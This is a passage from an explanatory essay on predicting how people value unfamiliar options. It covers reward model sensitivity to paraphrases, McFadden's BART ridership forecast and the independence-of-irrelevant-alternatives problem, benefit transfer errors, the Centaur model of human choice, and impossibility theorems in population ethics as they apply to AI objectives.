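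Other thresholds may be part of people's values themselves. Some moral philosophers think it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five, but permissible to do so to save a million. The verdict must change somewhere in between, and judgments about saving five or ten people don't show where.

Each of these thresholds could be described as a very steep slope instead of a jump, and no finite set of judgments can rule that out. Continuity alone therefore can't bound the value of more extreme options. A bound also requires a limit on how steeply value can change, and a threshold outside the range of options people have judged can exceed any limit their judgments suggest.

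### Which options count as near

Smoothness requires a way to measure how much one option differs from another. The range for two million birds was 300 dollars wide when we measured the difference in birds and 12 dollars wide when we measured it in tenfold increases. Both measures are reasonable, and smoothness gives no reason to prefer one.

With several features, we also have to decide how much each one counts. Pfister and Bühlmann point out that an option can be far from every judged option and still have a known value, if it differs only in features that do not affect value. In their simulations, half of the cases were inside the support. When they added cases in order of distance from the data, errors rose sharply after that half. When they instead added cases in order of the width of their bounds, errors stayed low for about three quarters of the cases, including many outside the support.

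Bounding the value of a more extreme option requires slopes taken from options people have already judged. Pfister and Bühlmann exclude extrapolation to new categories, where there are no slopes to use. Passing on one's memories is a new category unless someone first describes it as amounts of familiar things.

Chatbot replies have no obvious scale. "Take two tablets" and "take twenty tablets" differ by one word but could differ enormously in value, while two replies that share almost no words can give the same advice. People mostly care about the meaning, so a good value model should treat paraphrases as almost the same option. Researchers can test whether a model does this without knowing how valuable either version is.

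### The same meaning with a different score

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, a public set of paired replies in which one is known to be better. The changes include paraphrases, typing errors and altered formatting, and are meant to preserve the meaning or at least the ranking of the replies. All ten leading reward models tested became less accurate, and on some changes they did worse than guessing. In the original mathematics problems, the final answer was always in a box in correct solutions and under a heading in incorrect ones. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy in one case from over 95% to 73%.

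They also trained a reward model with an explicit demand for smoothness. For each reply *y*, they generated a paraphrase *ỹ* and minimised

(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + α(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *ỹ*))²,

where *s* is the human score and α sets the penalty for scoring the two versions differently. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy this model and an ordinary one lost.

| Test | Paraphrase: ordinary | Paraphrase: with penalty | All changes: ordinary | All changes: with penalty |
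|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 1.4 | 15.3 | 7.9 |
| Difficult chat | 6.6 | 6.4 | 16.6 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 3.9 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 5.5 | 20.7 | 15.8 |

The penalty helped with many changes that the model had never trained on, such as added quotation marks. On paraphrases themselves, it helped in two of the four tests and made little difference in the others. It also lowered accuracy on the original texts by between 2 and 6 points. Wu and colleagues still judged the model trained with the penalty better overall, because it was more accurate than the ordinary one on the altered texts in every test except safety.

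These losses probably understate how often verdicts changed, since a pair that goes from wrong to right cancels one that goes from right to wrong. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) proposes a more direct measure for robots. A reward model scores one recorded movement from 1 to 5 under several wordings of the same goal. If the movement gets a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another, the model has scored it as both a failure and a success.

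*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for paraphrases that would reverse the verdicts of three ordinary reward models on Anthropic's comparisons of harmful and less harmful replies. Among the pairs that each model had originally ranked correctly, the search reversed between 38% and 53%. This is a worst case, and randomly chosen paraphrases would reverse far fewer. The models had also ranked only 53% to 64% of the original pairs correctly, so many of their correct verdicts may have been narrow. But the worst case matters more when a reward model is used to train a system than when it only grades replies, because a system trained to earn high scores carries out a search of its own.

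Some of these paraphrases may not have preserved everything people care about. In one published example, the original reply to someone who drinks to feel better begins with the observation that alcohol seems to help him calm down. The paraphrase begins with "Wow" and calls alcohol his "go-to". The advice is the same, but the tone is more flippant, and a rater could reasonably mark it down. Wu and colleagues used a language model to write the paraphrases and checked only a small number by hand.

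Human raters are not fully consistent either, as the disease problem showed, so a reward model that copied people perfectly would fail some of these tests. Passing them is also a weak requirement, because a model that gave every reply the same score would pass.

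## Forecasting choices about options that did not yet exist

When a new product or service arrives, economists can compare what they predicted with what people do. The best-known case is the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway that opened around San Francisco in the early 1970s. Daniel McFadden, a Berkeley economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on choice, led a group that used the choices commuters made before BART existed to try to predict how many of them would ride it.

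### Travelling as a bundle of attributes

Most planners at the time used gravity models, which divide a city into zones and predict the number of trips between them. The predicted number for two zones rises with the number of people or jobs in them and falls with the travel time between them. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) explains that these models discard individual circumstances, such as whether a commuter has a car, and are little help in predicting the effect of a new railway.

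He instead described each way of travelling by its attributes, such as cost, riding time, walking time and waiting time. The utility a commuter gets from option *i* is

U*ᵢ* = V*ᵢ* + ε*ᵢ*, where V*ᵢ* = β₁*x*ᵢ₁ + β₂*x*ᵢ₂ + …

The *x*s are the option's measured attributes and the βs are their weights. The last term, ε*ᵢ*, covers everything the researcher can't observe, such as this commuter's fondness for reading on trains. She chooses the option with the highest U, but her choice looks partly random to the researcher, so economists call this a random utility model.

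McFadden (2001), in *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish text of his Nobel lecture, recounts how he connected this model to earlier work by R. Duncan Luce. If the ε terms are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the type I extreme value distribution, the probability of choosing option *i* is

P(*i*) = e^(V*ᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* e^(V*ⱼ*),

where the sum runs over all the available options. With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry rule, so reward models use a special case of the same formula.

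McFadden's colleague Kenneth Train published a detailed test of the method in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977). He estimated the weights from 771 workers who, before BART opened, drove alone, shared a car, walked to a bus or drove to one. A minute of walking counted as much as 2.7 minutes on a bus. Ten extra minutes of walking lowered V by 0.69, which halved the odds of choosing the bus over any given alternative.

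The model also included a constant for each way of travelling, which represents the average effect of everything left out, such as discomfort or fear of crime. Train could calculate BART's travel times, but he had no data from which to estimate its constants, so he gave it the constants of a bus reached the same way, on foot or by car. This assumed that the omitted factors would have the same average effect for BART as for buses.

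### Red buses and blue buses

The formula implies that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on which other options exist. Luce called this independence of irrelevant alternatives. It makes adding a new option easy. Suppose 60% of some group drive alone, 20% share a car and 20% take the bus. BART then opens, and it matches the bus except for ten more minutes of walking. It should attract half as many commuters as the bus, so the four options are in the ratio 60 : 20 : 20 : 10. BART gets 10/110 of the commuters, or about 9%, and every other option loses one eleventh of its users.

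It is hard to believe that a railway would draw drivers and bus passengers in equal proportion. An extreme example shows what can go wrong. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Commuters don't care about the colour, so half should still drive, and the bus passengers should split evenly between red and blue. But the ratio of drivers to red-bus passengers was 1 : 1, and under independence of irrelevant alternatives it has to stay there. The blue bus is as good as the red one, so the formula gives each option a third:

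| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus | Both buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue bus | 50% | 50% | | 50% |
| After, by the formula | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| After, realistically | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The mistake is to assume that the ε terms are independent. People's values stay the same when the blue bus arrives, so someone who dislikes the red bus for reasons that no researcher recorded will dislike the blue one for the same reasons.

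A common remedy is to group similar options. The model treats a commuter as choosing first between car and bus, and then between buses. In the standard version, the share taking either bus is 2^θ / (1 + 2^θ), where θ is between 0 and 1 and is lower when the unobserved parts of the two buses' utilities are more correlated. At θ = 1 the share is 67% again, at θ = 0.5 it is 59%, and as θ approaches 0 it falls to 50%. A forecaster can estimate θ from past choices among existing options, but has to judge which of those options a new one resembles.

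### What the BART model got right

The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden reports that his group predicted 6.3% and that the observed share in 1975 was 6.2%. His group's forecast looks less accurate in Train's figures, although economists often cite it as a triumph. The first two columns of the table include every way of reaching BART, and the last two exclude walking.

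| Way of travelling | Predicted | Observed | Predicted, no walking to BART | Observed, no walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The full model predicted nearly twice as many BART users as there were. Almost all of the error came from overestimating how many would walk to a station. The model predicted that 7.5% of commuters would do this, but only 0.6%, or four people, did. Train then removed those four people from the sample, removed walking to BART from everyone's options, and recalculated the shares.

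McFadden's published percentages match this second calculation for every way of travelling, and his sample of 631 has four fewer people than Train's percentages imply. So the famous 6.3% seems to be a prediction made after the researchers had seen the results and removed the worst failure from the problem. The full prediction was still closer than the official 15%, but not by much.

Even the 6.3% forecast had a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so an actual share anywhere from about 1% to 11% would have been consistent with it. McFadden acknowledges that his group was lucky to come so close. By his figures, the model gave people who took BART an average 29% chance of doing so, compared with 4% for people who drove alone. The model distinguished likely passengers from unlikely ones, but its probabilities implied that most of the actual passengers would travel some other way.

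The model overpredicted total public transport use by 37%, which is the kind of error the red-bus problem would produce. Train therefore tried two models that group the public options together. They still overpredicted use by 35% and 22%, and he concluded that the independence assumption was not a primary cause of the error. But the second model removed about two fifths of the excess, so the assumption may have mattered more than he suggests.

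He had more success with the constants. When he estimated a new model from choices made after BART opened, the constant for walking to BART was well below the one for walking to a bus, so something he had not measured put people off. He also tested whether a minute of riding, waiting or walking counted differently for BART than for a bus. He detected no difference, but with about 43 BART users in the validation sample, he could easily have missed a real one. Errors in the data contributed too. The computer simulation of the 1975 bus network started from a plan for 1980 that had more lines, which made walks to the bus look too short. That would explain why the model predicted too many bus passengers.

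BART was mostly a new combination of familiar attributes, and the weights on those attributes seem to have transferred reasonably well, but the constant did not. The constant resembles r(*o*) in de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value an outcome has apart from its known effects, which nobody can calculate for something new. Train based the constant on an analogy to buses, and nobody could tell that the analogy was poor until the railway opened.

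### New lotteries and new people

The railway is only one case. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compares economic models with two flexible machine-learning methods, random forests and kernel regression, using data on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. In each experiment, people reported their certainty equivalents for lotteries with two possible prizes. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount a person considers just as good as the lottery. For example, someone might say that a 50% chance of $100 is as good as $40 for certain.

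When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested the methods on the same group, the flexible ones predicted slightly better for most groups. They then trained the methods on one group and tested them on another. To make the results comparable, they divided each error by the smallest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted directly to the test group, so a score of 1 is about as good as possible.

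| Method | 5th percentile of scores | 95th percentile of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

Cumulative prospect theory is Tversky and Kahneman's model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. It did as well as a random forest when transfer was easy, but the random forest's errors were far larger when transfer was hard.

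Andrews and colleagues tested whether the flexible methods did worse because they had learned quirks of the people they were trained on. When they compared only groups that had judged the same lotteries, the economic model's advantage almost disappeared. So that advantage lay mainly in predicting responses to different lotteries.

This makes sense given how the methods work. A random forest predicts by averaging the answers to similar training cases, so its prediction can never exceed the highest answer in the training data. If that was $90, it will predict at most $90 for a 50% chance of $1,000. In the usual form of prospect theory, the value of a prize *z* is *z*^α and a probability *p* has the decision weight *w*(*p*). The certainty equivalent of a lottery that pays *z* or nothing is then

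*w*(*p*)^(1/α) · *z*.

If a 50% chance of $100 is worth $40, and value scales in proportion to the stakes, then a 50% chance of $1,000 is worth $400. People may well become more cautious when the stakes are ten times higher, which would make $400 too high, but it is probably closer to the truth than $90.

These results favour structural assumptions over pure flexibility when the options change, but they come from a narrow domain. Every option was a lottery with two money prizes. Psychologists and economists had studied such choices for decades, and prospect theory was designed to fit them. No comparable research or theory exists for most of what people value. Andrews and colleagues also warn that their guarantees assume the new group resembles a random draw from the same source as the old groups, and they doubt that forecasts like the one for BART meet that condition.

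### Carrying a value from one place to another

A government that wants to clean up a lake may need to know how much the improvement is worth to people nearby. A new survey takes time and money, so officials often borrow an estimate from a similar lake. Economists call this benefit transfer. In a value transfer, officials carry over a single figure, such as $50 per household per year. In a function transfer, they carry over a formula that relates the figure to factors such as income and lake size, then enter the data for the new lake.

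Researchers test benefit transfer by taking a place that has its own survey and comparing the local figure with one borrowed from elsewhere. If the borrowed figure is $50 and the local survey gives $36, the error is $14, or 39% of the local figure. *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?*, by Kaul, Boyle and colleagues, also found a median error of 39% among 1,071 transfers from 31 studies. The mean was 172% because a few errors were very large, with the largest about 7,500%.

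Transferring functions was more accurate than transferring single values, as expected if the relation between features and value is roughly the same in different places. Single values transferred more accurately between geographically similar places, and functions were more accurate when they drew on several studies. Changes in quantity, such as more fish in a river, transferred more accurately than changes in quality.

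Whether a 39% error matters depends on the decision. Suppose a clean-up costs $1 million and the transferred estimate of its benefits is $3 million. If that estimate is 39% too high, the real benefits are about $2.2 million and the clean-up is still worthwhile. If the estimate is $1.2 million, with the same error, the real benefits are about $860,000, which is less than the clean-up costs.

*Benefit transfer in Europe* (2004) examined how much people in different countries would pay to avoid episodes of ill health. Using one country's figure to predict another's produced an average error of 38%. Using a formula to adjust for income, health and other measured characteristics did not reduce the error, although the differences between countries were consistent. As with walking to BART, something unmeasured affected people's answers.

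These tests compare each transfer with a local survey, which is itself uncertain. Some of the error therefore comes from the local survey, and the transfers may be better than they look. But if people in both places overstate what they would pay, the two surveys can agree and both be wrong. James Murphy and colleagues compared hypothetical with actual payments in 2005 and found that the hypothetical ones were typically about 35% higher, so the local survey may be off by nearly as much as the transfer. People in the transfer tests also already knew what clean water and a bout of illness were like, so the main novelty was the place.

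### A language model trained on human choices

The models described so far each deal with one type of choice. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to predict behaviour in almost any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each experiment is written out as text, including its instructions and what the participant did at every step, and Centaur predicts the next choice.

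Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not trained on better than specialised psychological models did in nearly every experiment. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on tasks that differed from those in its training data, Psych-101. One test put a known task into a new story, another gave people three options instead of the two used in training, and a third used logical reasoning problems, a kind of task missing from Psych-101. Centaur predicted better than the original Llama in all three.

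The gains can be modest in absolute terms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) compares Centaur with a specialised reinforcement-learning model, a standard account of how people learn from rewards, on the same prediction task. The average negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better, was 0.51 for Centaur and 0.59 for the reinforcement-learning model. Centaur therefore typically assigned a probability of 60% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for the reinforcement-learning model.

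Critics have asked what Centaur learned. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall strings of 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Psych-101 includes a similar memory test, but only with strings about as long as people can usually recall. On much longer strings, Centaur behaved like a language model rather than a person.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding found a more specific problem. When they replaced a task's instructions with an order to pick a particular answer, Centaur often still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions. It may therefore rely more on patterns in the choices themselves, such as a tendency to repeat a choice that was just rewarded, than on what the options are. Such patterns help predict a participant's fiftieth choice in a game, but not how people would respond to an option that nobody has ever chosen. The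 test doesn't prove that Centaur ignores descriptions in ordinary tasks, since further training on one type of text can make any language model worse at following unusual orders.

It is also hard to say how novel the new tasks were. Changing the story or adding a third option is a small change to a familiar game. Psych-101 contained no logical puzzles, but Llama's vast training text very probably included similar ones, along with discussions of how people get them wrong.

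### Predicted choice and value

Even a perfect forecast of what people will choose would not tell us what they value. McFadden writes that perceptions shape people's choices, especially among unfamiliar options. For instance, drivers respond more strongly to a parking charge than to wear on their cars, even if both cost the same. A forecaster should model this difference because it affects how many people will drive. But a value model that included it would treat a dollar lost to wear as less important than a dollar spent on parking, and few drivers would agree with that if they saw the calculation.

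McFadden concedes that his group was, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons", and that it overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport. He thinks researchers can now do better by asking people detailed questions about hypothetical choices. Their answers may show how they imagine a new option before it exists, but what they imagine can still be wrong.

People's choices can also change as they get to know an option. According to an editorial in ACCESS Magazine, written about thirty years after BART opened, BART had 131,400 riders in 1975, about half its original forecast. By the time of the editorial, it carried about 313,000 one-way trips per weekday. Familiarity can explain only part of the increase, because the region's population had also grown by 34%, the roads were more congested and BART had added routes. Still, if the 1975 figure partly reflected inexperience,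 a model that matched it exactly would have captured first impressions rather than settled preferences.

Choices reveal the weights in a random utility model only relative to the spread of ε. Suppose two groups care equally about walking and waiting, but one chooses more erratically because its members are in a hurry. All of that group's estimated weights would be closer to zero, as if its members cared less about everything. The ratios between weights would stay the same, so the model could still show that both groups consider a minute of walking as bad as 2.7 minutes on a bus. But it could not show which group would benefit more from a shorter walk.

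A commuter's choice also concerns only her own journey. Someone who always drives may be glad that BART exists because it takes other cars off the road, and someone who rides it every day may think the money should have gone to schools. The share of trips by train doesn't measure either opinion. Surveys used in benefit transfer ask people what a public good is worth to them, which is closer to the question of what they value, but there is usually no later choice to check their answers against.

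Centaur raises the same issue more sharply, because Binz and colleagues designed it to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their successes. In one of its tasks, players can plan ahead or repeat whatever was last rewarded. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* treats any shift towards repetition as suboptimal, and notes that when Centaur plays the game, it mixes planning and repetition much as people do. A forecast should reproduce that mixture, but a system that inferred players' values directly from their choices might conclude that players who repeated rewarded choices cared less about winning.

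## Population ethics and rules that conflict when extended

Economists could check their BART forecast once the railway opened, but nobody can check a prediction about whether people would prefer a world of ten billion excellent lives to one of two trillion mediocre lives, because nobody has faced that choice. Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that ranks possible populations by how many people exist and how well their lives go. Derek Parfit gave the field its modern form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Philosophers in this field state their assumptions precisely enough to prove what follows from them, even for choices like this one.

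Suppose we can measure welfare, meaning how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it. A life at 100 is excellent, a life at 1 is barely worth living, a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person, and a life below 0 is bad for her.

### From separability to a sum

Many theories in the field start from three axioms:

- **Separability.** People whom a choice does not affect make no difference to which option is better.
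- **Dominance.** If the same people exist in two populations, and some are better off in the first and none are worse off, the first is better.
- **Continuity.** If one population is better than another, it remains better after any small enough change in people's welfare.

Separability is attractive because it lets us ignore the people a choice doesn't affect. Parfit discusses an example in which a couple are deciding whether to have a child, and it seems irrelevant how well the ancient Egyptians lived. But if a population's value is its average welfare, a child with a welfare of 60 makes the world better if everyone else who has ever lived averages 50, and worse if they average 70, so the couple would need to know how well the Egyptians lived.

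These axioms lead to ranking outcomes by adding up a separate contribution from each person's welfare. Suppose that raising Ann from 10 to 20 exactly makes up for lowering Carl from 50 to 44. By separability, this is true whatever Ben's welfare is. Carl's losses can therefore serve as a common measure of Ann's gains and Ben's. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with at least three people, a complete ranking that satisfies axioms like these always matches such a sum. If it also doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, everyone's contribution follows the same rising curve *g*.

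To compare populations of different sizes, suppose that adding a person at some welfare level *c* makes a population neither better nor worse. If separability also applies when new people come into existence, *c* must be the same for every population. The value of a population in which person *i* has welfare *u*ᵢ is then

V = Σᵢ [*g*(*u*ᵢ) − *g*(*c*)].

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proved several results of this kind. If we also assume that *c* is 0 and *g* is a straight line, V is total welfare and the theory is total utilitarianism. Anyone who accepts all these assumptions can rank populations of any size knowing only how good each life is.

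Total utilitarianism ranks two trillion people at welfare 1 above ten billion people at welfare 100, because the total welfare is two trillion in the first population and one trillion in the second. This ranking can be hard to believe, and Parfit called it the repugnant conclusion. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) defines the repugnant conclusion as the claim that for any perfectly equal population with very high welfare, there is a better population with very low positive welfare.

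Giving priority to the worse off doesn't avoid the repugnant conclusion. If *g* is the square root of welfare, an excellent life with welfare 100 contributes 10, and a life barely worth living with welfare 1 contributes 1. Just over 100 billion of the poorer lives then outweigh ten billion excellent ones, whereas total utilitarianism requires just over a trillion.

Raising *c* to 5 avoids the repugnant conclusion, because a life at 1 then contributes −4. But adding 100 people at 1 lowers the value by 400, while adding one person at −100 lowers it by only 105. Adding one person in agony would therefore be better than adding 100 people whose lives are worth living. This is called the Sadistic Conclusion. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) proves that any ranking based on welfare that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive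 results, including this one.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

One might blame separability for these problems, but one of Arrhenius's simplest theorems doesn't use it. The theorem states that no ranking of populations satisfies all four of these conditions:

- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
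- **Dominance Addition.** Raising the welfare of everyone in a population and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make it worse.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any number of people at the high level. There is some larger number of people at the low level for which moving everyone in both groups to the middle level would be at least as good.
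- **Quality.** At least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.

A numerical example illustrates a short proof by Thomas in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. Suppose that a million people at level 100 are the population that satisfies Quality, and that 99 million people at the low level are enough for Inequality Aversion.

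| Population | Members | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 200 million |
| B | 100 million at 2 | 200 million |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million |

Dominance Addition implies that A+ is at least as good as A, since the original million are better off and the new lives are worth living. Inequality Aversion implies that B is at least as good as A+, and Egalitarian Dominance implies that Z is better than B. Z is therefore better than A, but Quality implies that A is at least as good as Z. If 99 million people are not enough for Inequality Aversion, the same argument works with a larger number.

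Each condition seems safe in familiar cases. If everyone in a country becomes better off and more children are born into good lives, few people would think that made things worse. Problems arise because the phrases "some larger number" and "any population" extend the conditions to populations of every size. By total welfare, population A is better than any population of up to 33 million people at 3. Someone who had compared A only with populations of that size or smaller could accept both total utilitarianism and Quality without noticing a conflict. As with Count and Cap, her judgments would not show which one to give up for larger populations.

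Anyone willing to accept the repugnant conclusion can drop Quality, so Arrhenius's 2011 theorem replaces it with a condition that is harder to reject. He points out that total utilitarianism also implies what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For example, a million people at −100 and 201 million at 1 have a total welfare of 101 million, so total utilitarianism ranks them above population A. Someone who gives extra weight to suffering could accept the repugnant conclusion but reject the very repugnant one.

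The 2011 theorem keeps Egalitarian Dominance and adds four conditions:

- **Non-Elitism.** A slight loss to one person can be made up by raising enough worse-off people to her new level.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** A slight loss to one person, however badly off, can be made up by raising enough others from very low positive to very high welfare.
- **Weak Non-Sadism.** There is some number of terrible lives for which adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives.
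- **Weak Quality Addition.** Whoever else exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones for which adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of lives barely worth living.

Thomas found a mistake in the proof. His repaired version reaches a slightly weaker conclusion, which he considers not much less repugnant.

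### What people say when asked

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) put questions like these to 5,776 people in nine experiments. In one, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some as happy as if they were falling in love and the rest as unhappy as if they were being tortured. On average, participants thought about 76% would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't. This may be because they thought torture was more intense than love. But when another group accepted that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, the average was still 62%, though the most common answer was 51%.

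Participants no longer gave suffering more weight when the question was about adding one person. They rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Adding someone at +100 to a world of a million neutral people scored 5.06 and adding someone at −100 scored 3.08, almost equally far from 4.

These results lead to different verdicts on the same world. Suppose someone builds a world by adding, one at a time, 600 people at +100 and 400 at −100. If each happy person adds as much value as each unhappy one removes, the finished world is good. But when Caviola and colleagues asked about whole worlds using the same scale, participants required 72% of people to be happy, so this world, with 60%, would be bad. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may judge a change to a population differently from its final state.

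The ratings also depended on who else existed. Adding a happy person scored 5.64 when the world was empty and 4.74 when it already had ten billion neutral people. This doesn't strictly violate separability, because participants considered the addition an improvement in both cases. The ratings came from different groups, who may have judged the size of the change relative to the world they were imagining.

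In other experiments, participants compared whole civilisations. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, which they would not do if they cared only about average welfare. But they preferred one billion happy people to ten billion, although they were told that neither civilisation would be overcrowded or run out of resources. When total welfare was equal, as with 4,000 people at a welfare level of 60 and 6,000 at 40, they clearly preferred the higher average. Only 47% of participants recognised that the totals were the same, but the preference persisted among those who answered all the checks correctly.

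The next experiment compared 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with a larger but less happy population. In the table, 1 means that the smaller population is definitely better, and 7 means that the larger one is.

| Larger population | Participants told to answer quickly | Participants told to reflect |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
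| 1 million people at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

A billion people at 50 have 500,000 times the total welfare of the smaller population, but participants leaned towards the smaller one on average. Lives at 50 are far better than lives barely worth living, so these answers suggest that most people would reject the repugnant conclusion. But reflection moved the answers towards total welfare, and a system that learned from quick answers would rank the second pair differently from one that learned from slower answers.

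Because they cared about averages, participants even preferred to add suffering people to an already miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than the average person there. No simple principle fits all these answers, since participants cared about totals when the averages were equal and about averages when the totals were equal.

People's answers seem to depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes another survey by Caviola and colleagues, which asked people when they would press a button to create a new world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one, compared with about three in the torture example. This account is second-hand, and the Center is an advocacy group. David Reinstein summarised two expert evaluations of the 2022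 experiments for The Unjournal, a reviewing project. He considers the experiments a strong start that needs further work before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people in general think.

### Giving up a condition

In *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), the philosopher Michael Huemer accepts the repugnant conclusion. He argues that the principles behind it are more trustworthy than our reaction to it, because people have little feeling for very large numbers and may ask themselves which world they would rather live in rather than which world is better. The answers about birds in oil ponds, which barely changed with the number of birds, support his point about large numbers. But that point also casts doubt on Inequality Aversion, which is itself a claim about very large numbers.

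In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and colleagues published a joint statement making the more modest claim that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. The signatories disagreed about whether the conclusion is true, and some thought it made no sense. If their shared claim is right, an adequate theory need not satisfy Quality, but that doesn't establish total utilitarianism, and the 2011 theorem still holds.

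Rejecting separability allows theories that give some weight to average welfare, as the survey participants did. But it doesn't avoid the four-condition theorem, because none of the conditions involves people the choice doesn't affect. A theory based purely on averages violates Dominance Addition because it ranks A, where average welfare is 100, above A+, where it is only 2.

One could also reject continuity and hold that one excellent life is worth more than any number of mediocre ones. This violates Inequality Aversion, and Thomas explains why that condition is hard to reject. If one can get from an excellent life to a mediocre one in a finite number of tiny steps, each no bigger than the benefit of eating a gram of chocolate, then at least one of those steps must matter more than any number of larger gains to worse-off people. Some philosophers reply that no such finite series exists,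 but their view has trouble with risk. If we judge gambles by expected value, it implies that a one-in-a-trillion chance of an extra excellent life outweighs the certainty of any number of mediocre lives.

Knutsson thinks population ethics has a satisfactory theory, because he denies that some people's happiness can make up for other people's suffering. His view is a reason to reject General Non-Extreme Priority, which lets gains to happy people outweigh a loss to someone who is suffering. But everyone in A, A+, B and Z has a life worth living, so this objection alone doesn't show which of the first four conditions is false.

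Others give up transitivity, the principle that if Z is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then Z is at least as good as A. Arrhenius replies that one can restate the theorems in terms of what people ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. The restated theorems lead to a situation in which every available choice is wrong.

### Gaps in the ranking

A ranking does not have to compare every pair of populations. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem allows for such gaps, so an incomplete ranking still cannot satisfy all the theorem's conditions, but it can leave some comparisons open instead of contradicting a condition outright.

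Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, proves that at least two comparisons in such a cycle must be left open. If only one were open, the others would settle it by transitivity. He mentions as a plausible example a theory by the philosopher John Broome, in which the level *c* at which an added life is neutral is vague. Suppose *c* could be anywhere from 0 to 10 and *g* is a straight line.

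| Comparison | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | Dominance Addition | A+ is better if *c* is below about 1, otherwise A |
| B and A+ | Inequality Aversion | Equally good for every *c* |
| Z and B | Egalitarian Dominance | Z is better for every *c* |
| A and Z | Quality | A is better if *c* is above about 2, otherwise Z |

The theory leaves exactly two of the comparisons open, but this vagueness creates a problem. Suppose a policy lowers the welfare of the million people in A from 100 to 90 and adds 100 million people at 5. This is better than leaving A alone if *c* is below 4.9 and worse if *c* is above it, so the theory doesn't rank the policy as worse, even though it harms everyone who already exists and adds only lives in the supposedly neutral range.

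The gaps might exist because human values give a definite answer that we don't know. Or human values might be indeterminate here, so that no fact about people settles whether A is better than Z. With Count and Cap, judgments of longer lives would eventually show which function is correct. But if values are indeterminate, more judgments of A and Z would only record how each person responded to the question.

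The survey results are compatible with both possibilities. In one experiment with about 400 people, only seven said that a question about adding a person made no sense or that they didn't know the answer. But people can answer on a seven-point scale without already having a view, and the effect of telling them to reflect suggests that some were forming one as they answered.

### Fixed objectives for AI systems

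Eckersley argues that these theorems matter for any system that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives by maximising a fixed objective. His examples include autonomous weapons and software that allocates medical care. Any objective that ranks every pair of outcomes must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, even if it is learned from people.

A reward model gives each option a single number, so it cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose raters compare A with A+, A+ with B, B with Z, and Z with A equally often, and 80% of them follow the relevant condition each time. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are then all equal, so the model predicts a 50% split on every comparison. It would treat the raters as indifferent when they had strong but conflicting preferences. Eckersley similarly argues that when people are torn between objectives, current methods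 treat their answers as indifference or a lack of information.

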